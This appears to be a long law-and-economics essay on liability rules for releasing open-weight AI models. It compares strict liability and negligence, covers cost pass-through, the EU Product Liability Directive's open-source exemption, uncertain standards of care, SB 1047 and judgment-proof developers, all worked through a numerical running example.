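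Weil also prefers strict liability because it encourages developers to look for new precautions. He thinks negligence requires only well-established safety practices, while a strictly liable developer saves money whenever it reduces the risk further. Suppose another $10 million of research would produce a safeguard that cuts the expected harm from $60 million to $5 million. Under strict liability, the developer would then gain $5 million from publishing, even without a subsidy, so it would have a reason to do the research. Under negligence, it would save nothing by doing the research unless a court would treat skipping it as careless. But this incentive helps only if such a safeguard can be found, and Weil says nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe.

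### Useful capabilities that can also do harm

Ramakrishnan objects that a subsidy can encourage a developer to release a model without encouraging it to preserve the model's useful capabilities. A model that teaches programming unusually well could help a beginner become a hacker, and one that can explain the safe dose of a medicine can also help someone take an overdose. If the developer had to pay whenever someone misused such help, it would make the model refuse far more often than is desirable. A general subsidy would not change this, because the developer would receive the same amount for a less useful model.

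Suppose $50 million of the $200 million external benefit comes from the model's ability to find flaws in software, which helps companies fix them. The same ability helps criminals and accounts for $20 million of the $60 million expected harm. The developer can remove this ability before release at no cost, and it gains $30 million either way.

| $ million, careful open release | Ability kept | Ability removed |
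|---|---|---|
| External benefit | 200 | 150 |
| Expected harm | 60 | 40 |
| Value to society | 160 | 130 |
| Developer's payoff under negligence | 20 | 20 |
| Developer's payoff under strict liability, fixed subsidy of 200 | 160 | 180 |
| Developer's payoff under strict liability, subsidy equal to the external benefit | 160 | 130 |

With a fixed subsidy, the developer gains $20 million by removing an ability that is worth $30 million to society after subtracting the harm. A subsidy that fell by $50 million when the developer removed the ability would solve the problem. But officials would need to know what each ability was worth, and Ramakrishnan doubts that they could do this for a technology with so many unpredictable uses. He does not expect a legislature to create such a scheme soon, and he thinks that until one does, courts should hesitate to impose strict liability on activities with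 large external benefits.

Under negligence, the developer has no reason to remove the ability if a court would consider it reasonable to keep it. A court should reach that conclusion here, since removing the ability would sacrifice $50 million of benefits to prevent $20 million of harm. The court still has to value the ability, but only after an accident and only for the ability involved. A subsidy agency would have to value every important ability in advance.

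Ramakrishnan admits that developers might remove useful capabilities under a negligence rule too, because courts make mistakes and lawsuits are expensive to defend. He would let judges dismiss some claims early by ruling that the developer had no duty of care in that kind of case. American courts already make such rulings in other areas, holding, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid driving licences. These rulings could protect useful capabilities, but a broad one would free the developer from liability and leave it with no reason to take precautions.

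The government could also wait until someone is hurt, when it would have more information, and then pay a share of the damages in proportion to the benefits of the release. Ramakrishnan thinks this would amount to a public compensation scheme, and that it would be wasteful to make victims prove a tort claim against the developer before they could collect from the scheme. A levy that takes account of a model's benefits might avoid the lawsuits, but officials would still have to estimate those benefits.

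### How large is E?

There is little evidence on E for open-weight models. The GDP estimate that Özcan and colleagues cite covers all open-source software, not the extra benefit from one more model.

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, claims that AI developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable AI, while third parties bear most of the risk. He gives no figures. If he is right, third parties benefit little, but E for an open release could still be large because he groups customers with the developer. That grouping can make sense when customers pay for a service, but people who download free weights do not pay, so whatever they gain is missing from the developer's accounts and belongs in E.

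Valuing free software by how much its users save can overstate its benefit to society, because some of those savings may be profits that a rival loses. Suppose 5,000 companies switch from a rival developer's closed model, which costs each of them $50,000 a year, to the open one, which they can run on their own computers for $10,000. Together they save $200 million a year. The rival loses $250 million in revenue, and if it used to spend $15,000 serving each customer, its profits fall by $175 million. Society as a whole is therefore only $25 million better off. If this was the release's only external benefit and lasted one year, E would be $25 million, which is below the $40 million threshold.

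If the companies had been buying access from the developer itself, there would be nothing to subtract from E, because the developer's $30 million gain already accounts for lost subscriptions. If the companies could have used another open model that was almost as good, E includes only the new model's advantages over it.

Customers' savings can also understate E because they leave out the benefits to companies that could not afford the closed model and now use AI for the first time, and to outside researchers who study the weights. Ramakrishnan points out that research into how a model works internally often requires direct access to the weights, and that open models may keep a few large companies from dominating the market. If more competition leads other developers to cut their prices, people who never download the model may also benefit.

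Neither savings nor GDP is designed to measure harm. A criminal who saves $40,000 by using an open model adds to total savings just as a hospital does, and companies' spending on repairs after an attack can increase GDP. An estimate of the benefits therefore cannot show that a release is worthwhile until someone subtracts the expected harm, which is $60 million in the example.

The same capability can increase both the harm and the benefit. Ramakrishnan suggests that once many models can carry out cyberattacks, publishing another one might help defenders more than attackers. He cites the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which said in 2024 that the security community generally believes the benefits of open-sourcing security tools outweigh the harms. One reason the agency gave was that attackers often obtain such tools anyway. But this view is about tools made for security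 work, and Ramakrishnan considers the effect of AI models an open question.

E also depends on whose benefits count. Ramakrishnan mentions that American open models could increase U.S. influence over global AI standards, and that foreign governments could use the same models to strengthen their armed forces. An American legislature might add the first effect to E and count the second as a harm, while a legislature elsewhere might do the opposite. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about a release and still disagree about whether E exceeds $40 million.

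## Can a developer who gives weights away pass on the cost of liability?

When E is $200 million, the people who download the model gain far more than the $60 million of expected harm, so they could pay for the harm and still benefit. In most markets customers would pay for it, because a company that expects to be liable for the accidents its product causes raises the product's price. A developer that gives its weights away can't pass on the cost this way, because it doesn't charge for them.

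### How a price carries the cost

FindLaw's encyclopedia entry on product liability starts with a simple market in which many identical firms compete. The "full price" of one unit is

P = p + s + r(s)L,

where p is the basic cost of supplying it, s is what the firm spends on safety, r(s) is the risk of an injury and L is the loss if one happens. A firm that is liable for injuries has to charge the whole of P to break even. A firm that is not liable charges only p + s, and whoever gets hurt bears the rest.

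Suppose 20 million people would download the model in the running example if it were free. The $60 million of expected harm then comes to $3 per download, which a strictly liable seller could add to the price. People who valued the model at less than $3 would not buy it. If each copy really causes $3 of harm, this is the right result, because their use would do more harm to other people than it is worth to them.

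To see the effect on society, suppose 12 million of these people value the model at $16 each and the other 8 million value it at $1 each, so E is $200 million. The developer still gains $20 million in other ways after paying for its precautions.

| $ million, careful release under strict liability | Free copies | $3 per copy, harm falls with downloads | $5 per copy, harm stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
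| Downloads (million) | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Value to users, before paying | 200 | 192 | 192 |
| Income from copies | 0 | 36 | 60 |
| Expected harm | 60 | 36 | 60 |
| Developer's payoff | −40 | 20 | 20 |
| Value to society | 160 | 176 | 152 |

At a price of $3, the developer can afford to publish. Society is also $16 million better off than if copies were free, because the price discourages 8 million downloads that would do more harm than good.

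But the $3 is only an average. The harm in the example comes from one criminal who writes a worm, and a $3 price will not deter him. The people who drop out are probably harmless hobbyists. The seller then has to recover the full $60 million from the 12 million users who remain, so it charges $5, and society is $8 million worse off than with free copies. This is still much better than keeping the model closed. Charging for copies mainly raises money for the victims of this kind of harm and does little to prevent it.

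### Why free copies undercut the price

Neither price would last if buyers could share the weights. Suppose 200,000 people pay $3 before one of them posts a copy online. The developer collects $600,000, everyone else downloads the model for free, and the expected harm is $60 million again. Charging the early buyers more would not help much, because most of them could wait for the free copy.

Sellers of music and ordinary software face the same problem and still make money, partly because copyright lets them act against people who share copies. Model weights may not have this protection. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation describes a file of weights as basically data, with no copyrightable work in it. A developer could still make buyers promise not to share the file, but that contract generally wouldn't bind someone who found a leaked copy, because they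 never agreed to it.

Users still bear the cost of liability, but through lost access instead of a higher price. A strictly liable developer that cannot charge for copies keeps the model closed, so a user who would have paid $5 for a copy worth $16 to her cannot buy one.

### Other ways to raise the money

The developer already gains $20 million from a careful release, so it needs only another $40 million to break even under strict liability. It could try to earn this by publishing some components and charging for others. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) stress that openness in AI is a matter of degree.

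The developer could try to earn more from products that people use alongside the model, such as hosting. With 500,000 hosting customers, it would need an extra $80 from each. But other companies can host the same weights and undercut the developer, because they did not publish the model and do not owe the $60 million. Even without these rivals, the developer would have no reason to raise its hosting price after the release, because its expected liability does not depend on how many hosting customers it has. If charging $80 more were profitable, it would already be doing so. The liability therefore comes out of its profits, and it will publish only if those profits are large enough.

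A chipmaker is in a better position to recover the cost of liability, because it can sell more chips when a popular model comes out, whichever company hosts the model. Nvidia, for example, publishes its own models. Strict liability might therefore leave open release mainly to companies with a large related business.

A developer can also let most people use the weights for free while charging large companies, which is known as dual licensing. Meta's Llama licence restricts commercial use above certain user thresholds, according to TechTarget. If 200 companies paid $200,000 each, the developer would have its $40 million. Large companies are easy to find and worry about breaking licence terms, so this is more realistic than charging everyone $3. But the fee cannot exceed how much more the model is worth to a company than the best free alternative, and the doubts about copyright apply here too.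 Some developers are also moving to more permissive licences. DeepSeek has replaced its custom licence with the MIT licence on recent models, and Nvidia has adopted a standard licence that lets anyone use and modify what it covers.

Gated downloads, which require users to register or get approval, could help the developer collect fees and turn away suspicious applicants. But once someone leaks a copy, others can get the weights without registering or paying.

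The developer could instead sell indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's legal losses. Suppose 1,000 businesses together expect $10 million of claims from using the model. If each paid $50,000 for an indemnity, the developer would have $40 million left after paying those claims. But an insurer with no part in the release could offer the same protection for little more than $10 million in total. The developer could also ask its users to cover its own legal losses, but a hospital would be unlikely to accept the risk of other people's crimes, and the criminals themselves probably could not pay.

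Finally, the developer can try to reduce what it owes by disclaiming liability in the licence. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, explains in *Tainted Source Code* (2025) that American courts have mostly let contracts govern software failures since the mid-1990s, particularly when the only loss is financial, which has left users with little or no remedy. But a disclaimer does not bind someone who has never used the model or seen its licence, as may be true of the owner of a computer destroyed by a worm. It therefore does not reduce what the developer owes in the running example, where all the victims are strangers.

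### Harm to users and harm to strangers

Disclaimers may harm users less than they seem to, because users have other protections. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that the case for making firms pay for injuries to their own customers is often weak. A firm that sells a dangerous product loses sales when customers find out, and it may also have to follow safety regulations. For the few widely sold products that researchers had studied, liability had not measurably improved safety. Lawsuits also used up a lot of money. For every dollar that victims of product accidents received, the two sides together spent more than a dollar on legal costs.

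Legal costs would also raise the price. If the developer spent 50 cents on lawyers for every dollar it paid in damages, the $3 charge would become $4.50. A single $6 billion claim would probably cost less to litigate, per dollar of damages, than thousands of small ones.

A higher price can signal a risk to customers, but Polinsky and Shavell point out that this helps only if customers had misjudged the risk. Free weights have no price to send that signal. Users can still abandon a model that deletes their files and tell others about it, which would hurt the developer's reputation and any related business. This pressure is probably weaker than in the markets Polinsky and Shavell had in mind, such as cars and drugs, where regulation is stronger and buyers have more experience.

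They consider the case for liability stronger when the victims are strangers, such as fishermen whose catch is ruined by an oil spill or homeowners near a chemical factory that explodes. These victims are not customers, so the firm loses no sales by hurting them. Similarly, a hospital has little reason to stop using a good open model because a criminal used the same one to attack somebody else. If the hospital had to pay for its copy, liability could at least add the cost of that harm to the price. A free model has no price to raise, so liability loses this effect in the cases where the victims have the strongest claim to protection.

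### The European exemption

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), comes close to making liability depend on whether a business is behind the product, because Article 2 exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity".

The 1985 directive still covers products that reached the EU market before 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for national laws implementing the new directive. If a country misses that deadline, as Ireland was likely to, victims there generally cannot rely on the new directive to sue a private company until the national law passes.

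The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose and guide the courts, partly clarify what "commercial" means. Charging for software is commercial, and so is supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Posting software in an open repository does not by itself make it commercial, and non-profit organisations are normally exempt. But a free product can still be commercial, for example when a company supplies it as part of a sponsoring campaign. A chipmaker that publishes a model to sell more chips looks more like a sponsor than a hobbyist, though the recitals do not discuss this case.

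The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, has a similar but more detailed exemption. Under its recital 18, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 18*, the way a developer financed its software does not make the supply commercial. However, European Commission guidance treats paid enterprise editions and services monetised through the software as commercial activity, according to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*. If courts read the Product Liability Directive the same way, a developer that sold hosting or a paid edition to cover its liability could lose the directive's exemption.

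Some open-weight models may not count as free and open-source software. Under the directive's description, the source code must be openly shared and users must be free to use, modify and redistribute the software. A model with a licence like Llama's, which limits commercial use, probably fails this test. A model whose weights are public but whose training code is private may fail it too. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, explicitly mentions weights in its description of open models, as a comparison by Interoperable Europe shows.

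Losing the exemption might not cost the developer much in the running example. The directive compensates only individuals, and it excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. If $600 million of the worm's $6 billion of damage qualified, expected liability for a careful release would be at most $6 million. The developer would still gain at least $14 million by publishing, so it would publish. Victims would also have to show that the model was defective, which is harder when the harm comes from a crime than when the model fails in ordinary use.

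The exemption makes the most economic sense when a company builds a free model into a product it sells, because that company, not the non-commercial developer, is liable for the model's defects and can include the expected cost in its price. If a firm sells medical software to 10,000 clinics and expects the model's defects to cause $2 million of harm, it can add $200 to each clinic's bill. Even a small developer that charges for its software can ask the company using it to waive its right to recover damages from the developer. When a criminal downloads the weights directly, there is no company in between to pay for the harm and recover the cost through its prices. Gomes (2026) similarly notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that liability gives commercial actors incentives but leaves non-commercial misuse unaddressed.

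### Does the exemption revive charitable immunity?

Courts once protected charities from lawsuits by the people they injured, under a doctrine called charitable immunity. Choi's *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026) argues that special treatment for open-source AI relies on the same discredited idea. He accepts that giving away a model can be generous and very useful, but thinks the giver should still have to take due care. Atkinson's *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025) also rejects the view that openness alone makes generative AI legal or ethical.

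Choi compares donated code to donated food and blood. Under the common law, a person who gives away contaminated food cannot escape liability just because the food was free. Legislatures later protected donors to encourage donations, but usually kept them liable for negligence or gross negligence (extreme carelessness). Choi would hold code donors to a standard of professional or gross negligence, except when they publish academic research. He extends the principle to open weights.

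He also thinks it is impractical to make commercial vendors inspect all the free code they use. In one audit, 96% of codebases contained open-source code and 74% had high-risk vulnerabilities. The audit shows that vendors miss many problems, but they can usually disclaim liability, so it does not show how well they would inspect the code if they were liable.

Supporters of the exemption worry that liability would reach people who cannot pay for it. OpenForum Europe (2023), discussing the Cyber Resilience Act, warned that a broad definition of "commercial" could attach legal questions, obligations and possible fines to every act of publishing code. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* similarly objects to proposals in several US states to hold developers liable for misuse or modification by others. Choi cites a count in which about 7 million of 11.8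 million open-source projects have only one maintainer. Such maintainers could not raise a price or absorb a large judgment. The argument is weaker for the most capable open models, which cost far more to train than a hobbyist could afford.

The two sides are partly talking about different rules. The directive exempts non-commercial developers from liability without fault, but it leaves national negligence law in place. A victim may still be able to sue a careless donor in an EU country, which is roughly what Choi wants. His argument also does not require the donor to charge a price that it could raise. In the running example, the developer's $30 million gain covers the $10 million of precautions, and if it takes them, it owes nothing under negligence.

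A university might gain only $1 million from publishing the same model. Under a negligence rule, it would lose $9 million on a careful release, so it would keep the model closed and society would gain nothing. With complete immunity, it would publish without precautions, and society would gain $101 million compared with a closed release. If a $500,000 test would reduce the expected harm from $100 million to $80 million, a court might consider it grossly negligent to skip the test. In that case, a university liable only for gross negligence would run the test and publish, and society would gain $120.5 million.

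Choi's higher threshold therefore works better for the university than either ordinary negligence or immunity. It would work less well for the developer that gains $30 million. That developer would run the cheap test but skip the other precautions, so society would gain $149.5 million instead of the $160 million it would gain under ordinary negligence.

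## What does an unclear standard of reasonable care do to releases?

In the running example, a careful developer owes nothing under negligence, so it publishes and gains $20 million. This assumes the developer knows in advance what a court will accept as careful, but at present it can only guess. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, lawyers have struggled to build negligence cases against software developers because it is hard to say what the standard of care is. Following common practice may not protect a developer from liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner breached the duty of care by not having a working radio receiver on board. Most tugboats had none, but a receiver cost very little compared with the cargo that was lost.

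A court would also judge the developer after a disaster. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) describes research on hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an injury that someone should have seen it coming. It also cites an experiment in which judges preferred older products with familiar hazards to new products with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average.

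Let q be the chance that a court wrongly finds a careful developer negligent after the accident. The developer then expects to pay $60q million, a fraction q of what it would expect to pay under strict liability, so it keeps the model closed if q is above one third. If E is $200 million, that decision costs society the $160 million that a careful release is worth. The model should stay closed anyway if E is $10 million, so in that case the court's unreliability happens to produce the right result.

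### Too much care or too little

The developer can also respond by taking more care. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, model an injurer that has to choose its behaviour before it knows where a court will draw the line. They also published articles on the problem in 1984 and 1986. If h is the expected harm, expected damages are q × h, and a little more care saves the injurer approximately

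q × (fall in h) + h × (fall in q).

Society saves only the fall in h. The first term is smaller than this saving because the injurer might escape liability, and this encourages too little care. The second term benefits only the injurer, since a better chance of winning in court just shifts the loss to the victims, and this encourages too much care. The injurer takes too much care overall if the second effect is larger, which happens when h × (fall in q) exceeds (1 − q) × (fall in h).

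Suppose q is 0.4 and the developer can add a precaution that costs $8 million, lowers expected harm by $2 million and cuts q to 0.1. The precaution might be elaborate refusal training, which would impress a jury but which a criminal could remove after downloading the weights.

| $ million, open release | Usual precautions | With the extra precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain after paying for precautions | 20 | 12 |
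| Expected harm | 60 | 58 |
| Chance of losing in court after an accident | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Expected damages | 24 | 5.8 |
| Developer's payoff | −4 | 6.2 |
| Value to society if E = 200 | 160 | 154 |

The extra precaution saves the developer $18.2 million in expected damages. Only $0.8 million of this comes from the reduction in harm, and $17.4 million from a lower chance of being found liable. The precaution costs society $8 million and avoids $2 million of harm.

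The extra precaution is wasteful, but with q at 0.4, the developer would not publish without it. If E is $200 million, society is much better off with a release worth $154 million than with none. If E is $10 million, the precaution makes things worse, because it lets the developer publish a model that costs society $36 million.

Developers are more likely to take too little care when the outcome in court hardly depends on what they did. In the extreme case, a court cannot follow the technical evidence and rules against careful and careless developers with the same probability, q. A careless release then earns the developer 30 − 100q and a careful one 20 − 60q. If q is below one quarter, the developer skips even the worthwhile precautions. It takes them if q is between one quarter and one third, and doesn't release the weights if q is higher.

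In *Legal Error*, a survey of this literature, Schwartz (1998) concludes that too much care is the more likely result unless courts' views vary greatly. Calfee and Craswell show that injurers may take too much care even when courts are equally likely to ask for too much or too little. They find that too little care is most likely when sensible precautions would remove nearly all the risk, because an injurer that takes them has little remaining harm to pay for. In the example, most of the harm remains after such precautions, so the developer has a strong reason to reduce its chance of being found liable.

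Even so, Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. For example, a $1 million test might reduce expected harm from $60 million to $55 million but leave a record of dangers that the developer could not fully fix. If that record raised q from 0.1 to 0.2, expected damages would rise from $6 million to $11 million. Including the cost of the test, the developer would be $6 million worse off for running it, although society would be $4 million better off. Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about keeping records. They cite nuclear security research, conducted with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thorough records of good governance can greatly reduce an operator's exposure to liability. Both claims could be true, because a record of precautions helps the defendant, while a record of a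 danger it knew about and accepted may help the plaintiff.

In *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (2024), Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci also defend uncertainty, on the grounds that a clear standard pushes everyone towards the same level of care, although precautions cost some people more than others. For example, a safeguard might prevent $5 million of harm and cost a large company $3 million but a small one $9 million. Only the large company should install it. If a clear rule required it, both would install it, because skipping it would make them liable for all the harm. If skipping it merely raised q from 0.1 to 0.2, installing it would save each company $6.5 million in expected damages, so only the large company would install it.

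But Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci leave activity levels out of their model. In this example, the small company makes the right choice about the safeguard and still expects to pay $12 million. If it stood to gain less than that from publishing, it would keep its model closed.

### Paying only for the harm that carelessness caused

The analysis so far has assumed that a developer that loses in court pays for all the harm. Kahan (1989), in *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule*, argues that an injurer should pay only for the harm that proper care would have prevented, and that this would remove much of the incentive to take too much care.

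Schwartz explains the argument with Kahan's example of a fence around a cricket ground. The best height is ten feet, but every court mistakenly demands eleven. If the club builds a ten-foot fence, it owes nothing for a ball that flies over at twelve feet, because an eleven-foot fence would not have stopped it either. The club pays only for injuries from balls that pass between ten and eleven feet. Since ten feet is the best height, the extra foot costs more than the injuries it would prevent, so the club doesn't build it.

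By the same reasoning, the developer in the running example would skip the wasteful precaution. Even if every court faulted the developer for leaving it out, the developer would expect to pay only for the $2 million of harm that the precaution would have prevented. The precaution costs $8 million, so the developer publishes with only the usual precautions and gains at least $18 million.

This rule is harder to apply to a worm than to a cricket ball. If the criminal stripped out the model's refusals, a court can reasonably conclude that more refusal training would have made no difference. But if the complaint is that the developer should have removed more of the model's dangerous knowledge, it may be impossible to tell whether this criminal would then have failed. Schwartz thinks that when the question is difficult, courts often ignore it and award damages for the whole harm.

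Kahan's rule also gives the developer no protection if the court decides that publishing the weights at all was the breach, because the whole $60 million of expected harm then counts as harm caused by the breach. The cricket club ignores the courts' mistake because it would bear the full cost of the unnecessary foot of fence. The developer, by contrast, loses only $20 million by keeping its model closed, so it will keep the model closed if q is above one third, even when E is $200 million.

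Limiting damages also weakens the incentive to take precautions. A developer that skipped the $10 million of precautions would owe only for the additional $40 million of expected harm, so it would skip them if courts detected carelessness less than a quarter of the time. If it owed for the full $100 million, that threshold would fall to a tenth.

Calfee and Craswell consider changing the size of the award. Economists often recommend raising damages when injurers sometimes escape liability, for example by doubling them if courts hold only half of injurers liable. This can backfire when more care also improves the injurer's odds in court, and the best multiplier may be less than one. If courts awarded 40% of the loss in the example, the developer would gain $10.4 million with the usual precautions and $9.7 million with the wasteful one, so it would correctly choose the usual precautions. A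 careless developer that was sure to lose in court would still expect to pay $40 million, more than its $30 million gain. But victims who won would recover less than half of what they lost.

### Has liability discouraged innovation elsewhere?

In 1998, Schwartz found no evidence on how often courts make these mistakes or how injurers respond to them. Studies of innovation offer indirect evidence because they show what companies did when their liability risk changed.

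The most worrying parallel for open weights comes from medical implants. In the 1980s, a company called Vitek made jaw implants that each contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's polymer. The implants began to break up, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and 1,605 patients and spouses sued DuPont, which had earned a few thousand dollars in total from this use of its material. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, as did other large suppliers. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to serve implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

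*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) measures the effect on the companies that needed these materials. It compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants because those were the subject of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign implant makers, which had better access to foreign suppliers. The suppliers' innovation in polymers did not decline. Congress exempted most material suppliers from liability in 1998, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. The final version, published in 2022, reports the same pattern.

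DuPont resembles the developer of an open-weight model in that it sold a general-purpose input and collected almost none of the benefit from one of its uses. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where this could happen again. But the size of the effect depends on the supplier's earnings relative to its legal risk. In the running example, an accident has a 1-in-100 chance of happening, so legal fees alone would wipe out the developer's $20 million gain only if winning the resulting lawsuit cost $2 billion. DuPont's experience is a better guide to a university that gains very little from publishing, or to a model that attracts thousands of small claims. DuPont could also cut off existing customers, whereas a developer worried about liability could only withhold its next model, and people would continue to use the old ones.

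Lawsuits against the companies that made the product had a milder effect. Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020, a period that included 37 large groups of lawsuits with 215,483 cases. During the litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, the companies being sued were about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new product of the same type. They did not slow down in other product categories or file fewer patents, and new products recovered soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer. A general-purpose model, however, does not belong to a narrow category. If lawyers and developers treated all open-weight models as one type of product, a seven-year slowdown would affect most of the field.

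Other studies find that liability can encourage innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993), whose work Galasso and Luo summarize, looked at large American companies in the 1980s and found that those with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research and development relative to their size. The correlation may arise partly because companies with novel products have both high research budgets and high premiums. An earlier study by Galasso and Luo compared states over time and found that those that limited doctors' malpractice liability had 14% fewer medical device patents, as Crotti reported in *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (2016). This is probably because doctors who worry less about lawsuits are less eager to buy safer equipment. Hospitals that were liable for their use of AI might similarly pay for better monitoring tools, but a criminal who downloaded a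 model would not.

Doctors also provide the best-known example of excessive care, defensive medicine, which means ordering tests and treatments mainly to protect against lawsuits. Kessler and McClellan (1996) studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease and found that hospital spending on them fell by 5% to 9% in states that directly limited malpractice liability, without a substantial increase in deaths or complications. The extra care therefore seems to have achieved little. Developers may be less prone to this waste because they pay for their own precautions, while an insurer usually pays for a doctor's extra tests. But they may also have more reason to be overcautious, since no single patient's claim approaches $6 billion.

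### The dispute over SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature tried to write a duty of care for AI developers into law. The bill, SB 1047, applied to the most expensive models and to catastrophic harms, such as mass casualties. An early version required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe enough. Amendments that August replaced this with "reasonable care", the standard used in negligence law.

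Supporters of SB 1047 said developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under ordinary tort law. Opponents said nobody knew what that duty would require, especially of a developer whose model other people could modify. Hyperdimensional, which describes the bill as a tort liability bill but not a strict liability one, says it came "within an inch of becoming law". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of considering how people used them, so his veto did not settle the argument about reasonable care.

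The two sides' positions may have been compatible. A bill that restates an existing duty barely changes q. This answers the complaint that the bill would create a new burden, but it does not help a developer that already thinks q is above one third.

### Making the standard clearer

Judges could reduce the uncertainty by dismissing weak claims early through the no-duty rulings that Ramakrishnan proposes. Even if the rulings prevented only some mistakes, reducing q from 0.4 to 0.3, the careful developer's payoff would rise from a loss of $4 million to a gain of $2 million. It would then publish without the wasteful precaution if that precaution no longer improved its odds much. But broad rulings would protect careless developers too, and a ruling that protected only careful ones would require evidence about what each developer did, so judges would find it difficult to dismiss the case early.

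A government agency or standards body could instead write down what reasonable care requires. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, may already carry weight in negligence cases. Even an imperfect written standard can improve on an uncertain one. If it mistakenly required the $8 million precaution but protected every developer that complied, the developer would gain $12 million and publish. With E at $200 million, the mistake would cost society $6 million, whereas an uncertain standard that stopped the release would cost it $160 million. With E at $10 million, the written standard would do harm, because the developer would publish a model that should stay closed.

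The wording of a standard can also discourage safety measures. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, criticizes the Restatement (Third) for defining a malfunction as any departure from what the manufacturer intended. An airbag is meant to inflate under specified conditions, so it can work as intended and still fail to save a passenger. But an AI safety measure often has a goal such as "filter harmful content", so every harmful output that gets through counts as a malfunction, however good the filter is. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax", and a developer could avoid it by leaving out the filter.

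Hyperdimensional suggests a compliance defence, under which a company that met the industry's best practices would be effectively safe from liability. A startup that thought it had a better method could ignore those practices and insure itself against lawsuits. The main concern raised in Hyperdimensional is that courts would gradually weaken the protection, as they have weakened other limits on liability.

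Medical devices provide some evidence that such a defence can work. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that makers of devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review were largely protected from lawsuits under state law. Galasso and Luo found that litigation over these devices then declined, which prevented the fall in new products that usually accompanied such litigation. But the agency had examined each of those devices before it went on sale. No agency does this for open-weight models in the United States, and a defence based on best practices that developers wrote for themselves could protect a release that an independent reviewer would have stopped.

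## What happens when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay?

Every example so far assumes that a developer who loses in court can pay the full $6 billion. Google or Nvidia could, but most start-ups and research institutes could not. Economists call an injurer that cannot pay in full *judgment-proof*. Its victims are not fully compensated, and the threat of a lawsuit has less effect on its decisions before an accident, because it cannot lose more than it has.

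*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes someone with $30,000 who might have to pay $100,000 in damages. That prospect affects them no more than a $30,000 judgment would. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, because it would lose only the $100 million.

### How assets change the developer's choice

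In Shavell's model, an injurer spends x on care, which reduces the probability of an accident, p(x). If the accident causes a loss of L, the best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x) × L.

If the injurer has assets of A, which are less than L, and doesn't mind risk for its own sake, then under strict liability it minimises

x + p(x) × A.

The injurer therefore takes too little care, and if A is small enough it takes none. Under negligence, it can also escape liability by taking the care the court requires. It will do so if that care costs less than the lowest combined cost of care and expected liability, x + p(x) × A, that it could achieve by taking less care.

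In the running example, precautions cost $10 million and reduce the probability of the accident from 1 in 60 to 1 in 100. If the developer's assets are A million dollars, then under strict liability it expects to gain 30 − A/60 million from a careless release and 20 − A/100 million from a careful one. Precautions reduce its expected payment by A/150 million, so they are worth their cost to the developer only if its assets exceed $1.5 billion. Above $2 billion, even a careful release loses money. Under negligence, a careful developer pays no damages and gains $20 million whatever its assets. Precautions then save it the full expected payment of A/60 million, so it takes them if its assets exceed $600 million.

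| Developer's assets | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $600 million | Publishes without precautions | Publishes without precautions |
| $600 million to $1.5 billion | Publishes without precautions | Publishes with precautions |
| $1.5 billion to $2 billion | Publishes with precautions | Publishes with precautions |
| More than $2 billion | Keeps the model closed | Publishes with precautions |

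Under strict liability, a developer with $1 billion expects to pay $16.7 million if it is careless and $10 million if it is careful, so precautions save it $6.7 million. Under negligence, they save it the full $16.7 million. Precautions reduce the danger by the same amount under both rules, but under negligence a careful developer also owes nothing for any harm that still occurs.

For developers with between $600 million and $1.5 billion, negligence leaves society $30 million better off than strict liability does, whatever the value of E. This holds even when strict liability would be the better rule for a developer that could pay in full. Victims as a group also do better under negligence, although a careful developer pays them nothing. If the developer has $1 billion, victims under strict liability suffer $100 million of expected harm and receive $16.7 million of expected compensation,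 a net loss of $83.3 million. Under negligence, their expected loss is $60 million.

Between $1.5 billion and $2 billion, the developer's limited assets happen to offset the overdeterrence that strict liability can cause, so it publishes with precautions. That is the right decision if E is $200 million but not if E is $10 million.

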